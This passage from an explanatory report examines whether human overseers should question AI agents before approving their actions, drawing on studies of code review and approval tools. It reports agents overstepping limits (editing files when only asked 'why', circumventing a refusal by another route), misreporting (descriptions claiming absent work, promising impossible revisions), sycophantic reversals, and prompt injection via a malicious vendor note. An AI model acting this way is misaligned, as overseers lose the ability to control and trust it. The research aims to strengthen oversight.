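Human authors answer many such questions in the discussion. Estes and colleagues propose giving reviewers a short summary of the agent's log instead, with each item linked to the step it came from. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as its own explanation, since that reasoning may not have produced the edit. It would also state whether the agent had passed the project's tests or only a script it had written itself. They have not yet tested whether the summary improves decisions.

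An approval request could include answers to several of these questions in the same way. Questioning would still help confirm the overseer's understanding, because software can't predict what a particular overseer will misunderstand.

A good question can also produce evidence that lasts beyond the conversation. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) proposes that when an AI assistant asks an author for a regression test, a check that fails if an old fault returns, the request should be judged partly by whether it leads to useful evidence. If a reviewer asks "Does this handle an empty file?" and the author adds a test with an empty file, the reviewer can rely on the test result instead of the author's word.

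### How the description steers the reviewer

Reviewers usually read the author's description before they ask anything, so it can influence what they look for. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human-written descriptions in which authors who stated what feedback they wanted tended to get more engagement and more merges. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents describe their changes in different styles, and that reviewers' engagement, response times and merge decisions vary with the style. Agents also differ in the quality and kind of work they submit, so the descriptions may not have caused these differences.

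Labels also affect how people review code. Estes and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers spent longer on code labelled as written by a language model and paid attention to whether its logic was correct. The reviewers also used the prompt that produced the code as a statement of what the code should do. Using the prompt this way is a sensible check on whether an agent followed instructions, but reviewers could pay less attention to anything the prompt left out.

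Descriptions can also be wrong. Estes and colleagues cite a study of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common mismatch was a description that claimed work the diff didn't contain. A reviewer can find this kind of error without asking the agent, by comparing the description with the diff.

### When an agent wrote the change

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written code changes in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each project had at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% of the changes had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%.

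These figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects with both agent-written and human-written requests, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. People's comments differed more. About 26% of those on agents' requests were commands to an AI agent, such as an instruction to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on humans' requests.

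*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift from asking to instructing. The researchers analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and used a language model to classify the comments. People started 6,519 of these conversations about agent-written code and 116,874 about human-written code.

| Comments by human reviewers | On human-written code | On agent-written code |
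|---|---|---|
| Opening comment mainly seeks understanding | 31% | 17% |
| Comment contains a question | About 43% | About 23% |
| Comment suggests a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness | 11.7% | 32.6% |

Reviewers may ask agents fewer questions because they expect poor answers, or because they gave the agent its task and already know the reason for the change. The second explanation fits *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,105 performance fixes by agents. The person who ran the agent also did the merging for 81% of the merged fixes from Codex, 84% of those from Claude Code and 95% of those from Cursor. These people were in much the same position as an overseer who wants the task finished.

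Discussions of agent-written code are slightly longer than those of human-written code, even though they contain fewer questions. Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more exchanges per conversation. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Pull requests from all five agents still merged faster on average.

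A long discussion may signal trouble more than careful review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that, of the agents studied, GitHub Copilot had the lowest acceptance rate for its pull requests and drew the most human comments on them, an average of 1.31 compared with 0.05 for Codex.

### Does the agent explain the change or rewrite it?

When a reviewer asks why the code does something, a human author can defend it, change it or admit a mistake. An agent may revise the code without explaining it.

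In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with an AI model playing the user. This user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

In one session, the user asked why Kimi K3 had chosen to let a failure pass silently, and whether this would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files, and one of its changes was something the user had never mentioned. A person checked ten of the sessions and found that three of the edits flagged by the automated judge affected only comments or documents, so edits that changed how a program worked were probably less common than the totals suggest.

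Suppose an overseer asks an agent, "Why are we paying this supplier twice?" and the agent replaces the two payments with one. The new proposal may be correct, or the supplier may have sent two genuine invoices for the same amount. The overseer still doesn't know which, and now has a different proposal to review. Software could prevent this by blocking the agent from changing anything while it answers.

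Agents also give in to mistaken criticism. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models judge whether code met a list of requirements, then sent them a complaint that gave no example of a failure. The models' confidence fell by about as much for requirements the code met as for those it didn't. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement had been met. In longer coding sessions with simulated users, agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model.

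An overseer who writes "This looks wrong" and gets an apology therefore learns little about whether anything is wrong. A neutral question might work better, but Bui tested only complaints, and only on Gemini models.

Models that recorded their claims and confidence before reading the complaint, and had a rule for using that record, reversed only one of 6,130 correct judgments. In a separate test on finished reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led models to spoil 54.7% of the sound drafts. That share fell to 12.0% when they made the record before reading the criticism, but only to 45.3% when they made it afterwards.

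Repeated requests can have a similar effect. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that coding agents kept changing code that was already sound, sometimes removing what they had added a few turns earlier. An overseer who keeps asking for improvements may get different proposals without getting closer to a safe one.

Agents can also promise revisions they can't make. In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer asked an agent to split its change into two pull requests. The agent agreed to create the second one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. The discussion went on for another 11 turns.

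Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change that stayed in the merged project, compared with 17.5% for agent-written code. The lower figure understates how often reviewers' comments on agents' code led to changes, because it excludes the conversations that continued with further exchanges with an agent, which were about two thirds of the total.

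### Do questions prevent later defects?

None of these studies links reviewers' questions to fewer defects after merging. Most measure whether a change was merged, which is a poor substitute for counting defects. For example, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests were merged 68% of the time when only people reviewed them and 45% when only AI systems did. People may have chosen to review more promising requests, or they may have approved more faulty code.

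*Merged, Not Measured* found that 57% of the performance fixes it studied were merged. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, usually decided quickly and gave no reason. When the researchers re-ran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. A maintainer could have asked the agent whether the code was faster, but timing it would have given a better answer.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring defects. It used an automated scanner to look for security flaws in code from almost 18,000 coding sessions, which developers had agreed to share. Code written almost entirely by agents had roughly 3.8 times as many flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. The sessions involved different people and tasks, so the agents may not account for the whole difference.

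About 18% of users' prompts in these sessions asked for help understanding code. Researchers could use the same data to test whether users who ask more about a change commit code with fewer flaws. People may ask more questions about difficult or suspicious code, which could make questioning look harmful, so the test would have to account for this.

Questions may be worth asking even if they don't prevent defects, because people usually maintain the code later. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people made 1,816 of 2,070 later modifications to agent-written code (87.7%). Someone who understands why the code works as it does will find it easier to change safely. An overseer approving a single payment gets much less of this benefit.

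### Code can be run and reverted

A reviewer who doubts an author's answer can run the code on a separate copy of the project, where a failure does no harm. If a fault still gets through, the team can usually restore the earlier version from the project's history. These safeguards can make it reasonable to approve code quickly with few questions, so reviewers' habits are a poor guide to how much questioning a riskier action needs.

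A payment or a message often can't be taken back. Reverting code doesn't always undo its effects either, since a faulty program may already have deleted records or exposed private data.

An overseer can inspect a file before the agent sends it, much as a reviewer reads a diff before merging. Before approving a payment, the overseer can check the amount and account number against the invoice, but can't make a trial payment to find out whether the account belongs to the supplier.

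## When is questioning worth the time, and how should it be done?

An overseer with 200 requests to approve can't discuss each one. With the fullest written request that Hossain and colleagues tested, a decision typically took 33 seconds, so 200 decisions would take about 1.8 hours. A heavy user could face that many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some people turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The table assumes that each question takes a minute, including the wait for an answer.

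| How often the overseer asks two questions | Extra time | Total for 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 1.8 hours |
| On 5% of requests | 20 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| On every request | 6.7 hours | 8.5 hours |

A minute per request leaves little time to check the agent's answer against a file, yet questioning the agent about every request would still fill a working day. The overseer could question it about ten requests without filling the day, but needs a way to choose which ten.

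### A break-even rule

Questioning is worth its cost when:

chance of harm × cut in unsafe approvals × size of the harm > cost of the time + cost of wrongly refused work

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, questioning cuts the unsafe approval rate by ten percentage points, and questioning each request takes two minutes of the overseer's time, which costs $2. Of 1,000 requests, ten are harmful, and questioning stops one that the overseer would otherwise have approved. Questioning all 1,000 costs $2,000, so it is worth the time only if the harm prevented exceeds $2,000, ignoring wrong refusals. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the harm has to exceed $20,000.

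Wrong refusals raise these thresholds. If questioning lowers the approval rate for legitimate actions by two percentage points, and each wrong refusal costs $20 to fix, the cost rises by about 40 cents per request and the first threshold becomes roughly $2,400. If each wrong refusal costs $200, the threshold is about $6,000. Questions might instead clear up mistaken objections, as meetings did in the software inspection experiments, and questioning would then save money by reducing wrong refusals.

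The hardest number to estimate is how much questioning reduces unsafe approvals. If it reduces them by two percentage points instead of ten, the harm has to exceed $10,000 for questioning to be worth the time, even when 1% of requests are harmful. Questioning could also increase unsafe approvals. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people became about 23 percentage points more likely to agree with a single AI adviser that was wrong. If an agent's answers had that effect on overseers, questioning would be counterproductive however much harm was at stake.

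The overseer should also compare questioning with other uses of the same time. Checking the columns in report.csv might take 20 seconds, or about 33 cents of the overseer's time. If that also cut unsafe approvals by ten percentage points, it would be worthwhile for any harm above about $330.

Some harms, such as exposing a supplier's private data, have no obvious price. The overseer can then apply the rule in reverse by asking whether they would pay $2,000 to avoid the harm. Most people would probably pay that to prevent a leak to an outside company, but not to prevent a failed test run.

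### Does questioning relieve fatigue or add to it?

A conversation might keep an overseer alert by breaking up a run of identical prompts, but it takes more effort than clicking a button. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested displays that force people to think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was based on the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice.

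| When the AI system was wrong | Advice shown at once | Displays that force thought | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient it suggested | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

People found the system more complex with the forcing displays but rated the task as no more difficult. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that an interface can make people think harder without making the work feel harder. But people using these displays still did worse than those who had no advice, and overreliance on the full decision, which included the replacement, did not fall significantly. On that decision, only people who enjoy effortful thinking made significantly more correct choices when the AI system was wrong. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so we can't tell from it how people would feel after a day of approvals.

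Other studies measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, scores rose as the request included more evidence, so reading alone can be tiring. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared a structured control panel for supervising an agent with a conversational agent. The average score was 29.8 with the panel and 39.1 with the conversational agent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Participants watched replayed runs and didn't set the tasks themselves.

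Better tools for inspecting an agent's work seem to make inspection less tiring. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tool for reading long agent records, and 13 of its 14 test users reported a lower workload than with the comparison display. In *AgentStepper* (2026), developers who used a debugger to step through an agent's run reported a lower workload than a control group. Participants in both studies had to understand a run but did not have to approve anything. Still, an organisation worried about fatigue has more reason to improve the record of the agent's work than to add a chat with the agent.

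Long use of AI may also weaken the skills that overseers need to ask good questions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which people lose practice as a system takes over their work and so are least prepared when they have to step in. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from self-reports and from studies of AI use in other work.

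Questioning could speed up this decline if overseers just ask "Is this safe?" and let the agent judge for them. It could slow the decline if they read the log first and ask about specific actions, such as why the agent opened the raw invoices, because they would still be practising the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. They suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. This would show whether overseers still ask about suspicious requests, which counting their questions would not.

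### Which actions should trigger questions?

One option is to let the agent decide when to involve the overseer. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that agents are unreliable at this. The benchmark contains 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally first asked ten models to choose a response to a proposed action, then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools.

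Every model asked the user less often when it was doing the task than when it was making judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of the judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks, even though it could have asked at any point during a task. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause of the gap isn't clear. An agent that describes itself as careful about permission may still not stop to ask during a task.

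The models also responded unevenly to features that should matter. They chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often, depending on the model, when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, although that visibility is what makes sending report.csv risky. Each feature appeared in only three families of scenarios, so these figures may not hold more widely.

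The three models Pochampally tested got at least 97% of cases right when the correct decision followed from a written rule. An organisation should therefore write down which actions need a person's attention, and have the harness enforce the list rather than rely on the agent's judgment. Actions that can't be undone and actions that send data outside the organisation are obvious candidates. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would also help overseers decide when to spend time on questions.

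Overseers could also question the agent when evidence is missing. The software that Hossain and colleagues built classifies each action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. It returned "unknown" for six of 120 harmful actions and two of 120 harmless ones. If those rates held for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the overseer would receive about 170 unknown cases, of which five would be harmful. The chance of harm among them would be about 2.9%, compared with 1% overall, so the break-even harm would fall from $2,000 to about $680.

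The software also missed some harmful actions, and an overseer who asked only about unknown cases would never question those. Questioning a random sample of allowed actions would catch some of them and also show how often the software was wrong.

### Mathematical models of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out in *When Should Users Check?* how to place checks during a long task to minimize the total time it takes. In their model, a person who finds a problem at a check goes back to the last point they verified and inspects each step until they find the first error. They correct it, and the agent redoes everything from there. Checking more often leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error, but wastes time when nothing is wrong.

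The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. For each step, it finds where to put the next check to minimize expected time, based on how reliable each step is and how long checking and redoing take. In one example, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. The best schedule includes checks after the second, third and fifth steps, but not after the fourth.

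In a test with 48 people, this schedule shortened tasks by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred it. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so checking during the task would probably save less time with a more reliable agent. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse, so a person should check it before the agent sends it, even if checking later would save time.

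Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model oversight as a game in which, at each step, the agent either acts alone or asks the human, and the human either trusts or oversees the agent. Asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. They prove that, under certain conditions on these penalties and on how the two sides' interests align, whenever the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the human is no worse off.

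Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock. The pair learned to ask and oversee at risky points and committed fewer safety violations. But in this game the human can change an action only if the agent has asked. The game was designed for agents that cause harm by accident, and it would not protect against an agent that avoided asking to hide something.

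### Before the first question

The overseer should read the independent log before talking to the agent, to know what to ask and be able to recognise a false reply. The curbside consultations showed how much a doctor can miss by asking questions without access to the patient's record.

Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement in a written request to the events that support it, and marking any gaps in the record. The overseer can then start by asking about the gaps.

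If the overseer still has doubts, they should note a provisional verdict and a reason before questioning the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to adopt an AI system's view if they see it before forming their own. Buçinca and colleagues provide some support, since one of their three forcing displays made people choose before seeing the AI's advice. But the effects of the three displays did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any interruption that makes people think.

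A provisional verdict would also let an organisation measure how questioning affects overseers' decisions. The organisation could plant some harmful requests among the real ones and compare overseers' verdicts before and after they question the agent. If overseers switch from refusing the planted requests to approving them more often than the reverse, questioning is making them worse at stopping harm, and the organisation should restrict or stop it.

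### During the conversation

The maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests asking questions whose answers the overseer can check quickly. For example, the overseer could ask "Which log entry shows where these rows came from?" rather than "Are you confident?", since they can't check the answer to the latter.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest questions for the overseer to answer, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" An overseer who answers this before questioning the agent knows what to look for. One who writes "a file with no individual rows", for example, is less likely to settle for a fluent account of what auditors need.

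It isn't clear how many questions to allow. In a study by Khan and colleagues, language model judges became more accurate over up to six rounds of consultancy, but doctors who asked more questions in curbside consultations didn't get more accurate information. Until someone tests this for approvals, the time budget is the best guide. The overseer could stop after two answers unless the next question would lead to a particular file or log entry. A limit would also give a persuasive agent fewer chances to add to its case.

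A second model could do the questioning, since the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did about as well when they only read a transcript of a model's questions. If reading the transcript took 30 seconds, the overseer's time would cost 50 cents. With a 1% chance of harm and a ten-point cut, the break-even harm would be $500. This leaves out the cost of running the second model. The overseer would also get less practice at asking questions.

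The second model could instead argue against the proposal. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy in several of the experiments above, so there is better evidence for rebuttal than for questioning alone. The second model would be most useful if it could read the independent record, because a critic that sees only the agent's account may accept the agent's mistakes. Developers should test how often it objects to harmless actions, since a critic that objects to everything would add to the overseer's work and lower the approval rate for legitimate actions.

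After questioning the agent, the overseer should decide separately whether to approve the exact action. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever a model's task had ended with a question. The models then took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing. A casual "yes" can therefore mean different things to the overseer and the agent. If the agent has changed the recipient or the file during the conversation, the software should display the new version and ask for approval again.

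### When the evidence is missing

Sometimes the record and the agent's answers don't give an overseer enough information to decide. Hossain and colleagues tested a strict policy in which software blocks unknown cases as well as violations. They ran two agents on tasks with planted malicious instructions and on matching harmless tasks.

| | Unauthorised actions carried out (of 120 runs) | Harmless tasks completed (of 120 runs) |
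|---|---|---|
| First agent, nothing blocked | 52 | 104 |
| First agent, strict policy | 6 | 100 |
| Second agent, nothing blocked | 58 | 110 |
| Second agent, strict policy | 7 | 106 |

The policy prevented most of the harm with only a small downside and no human involved, but it depends on a good log. When the researchers removed part of the log, blocking unknown cases reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. An organisation with incomplete logs would have to either refuse a lot of legitimate work or rely on the agent's word, and would do better to fix the logs.

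Refusing an irreversible action is a sensible default when evidence is missing. The overseer can make the refusal less disruptive by saying what would change the decision, such as a new file that contains only totals. This also tells the agent which outcome is off limits. For example, "No invoice rows may leave the company" rules out more than a refusal to send one file. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

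### What current products allow

Most products allow more discussion before an agent starts work than when it is about to act. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Actions and the default settings of Manus, a general-purpose agent, only let the user allow or deny an action. The coding agent Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let reviewers attach comments or changes. Devin asks for a review of its plan and, later, of its finished code.

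Claude Code users can question the agent indirectly. According to Anthropic, the agent stops if they choose "No" on a permission prompt in the main conversation without adding a comment. They can then ask about the command in the chat before letting the agent try again. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, users can also press Escape to interrupt the agent partway through its work, and Ctrl+O to see its tool use in detail. These features let an overseer check the record and then ask questions, but the overseer has to think of doing so.

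Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything. The user can question the plan and ask for changes. Questioning a plan is cheaper than questioning individual actions. If a plan covers 40 actions, two minutes of questions cost about five cents per action.

For *Waypoint* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use such plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan. Being able to ask questions had not kept these people from approving plans out of habit.

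Felder and colleagues then built a plan reviewer that displays the agent's assumptions separately. It labels each one to show whether it rests on evidence in the code, an outside source, a test still to come, or only the agent's assertion. The user can reject an assumption, comment on any passage, edit the text or add a test that the finished work must pass. Anything the user doesn't reject counts as accepted, which avoids another series of confirmations but lets an inattentive user approve an unsupported assumption.

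Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the tool, their comments and changes focused more on what the software should do and how to test it. They felt more in control, but took longer. The comparison didn't involve harmful plans, so it can't show whether the extra time would prevent harm.

Reviewing a plan also can't replace approval of risky actions. In the invoice example, the original plan would have been to send totals to the auditor, and the agent could have answered every question about it accurately. The agent read the malicious vendor note only after it started work. Practitioners told Felder and colleagues that agents sometimes depart from an accepted plan even without such interference.

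### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include certain uses of AI in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. It probably would not cover an agent that reconciles invoices. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

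None of these requirements obliges a company to let overseers question the system. A clear written request, a reliable log and a way to stop the agent might be enough to comply. Questioning could help overseers interpret an output, but it might not help them guard against overreliance, which remained a problem in the loan experiment by He and colleagues. A company that adds a chat to meet Article 14 would need to test whether overseers who use it still reject bad proposals.

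The requirement does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI systems that serve as safety components in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.
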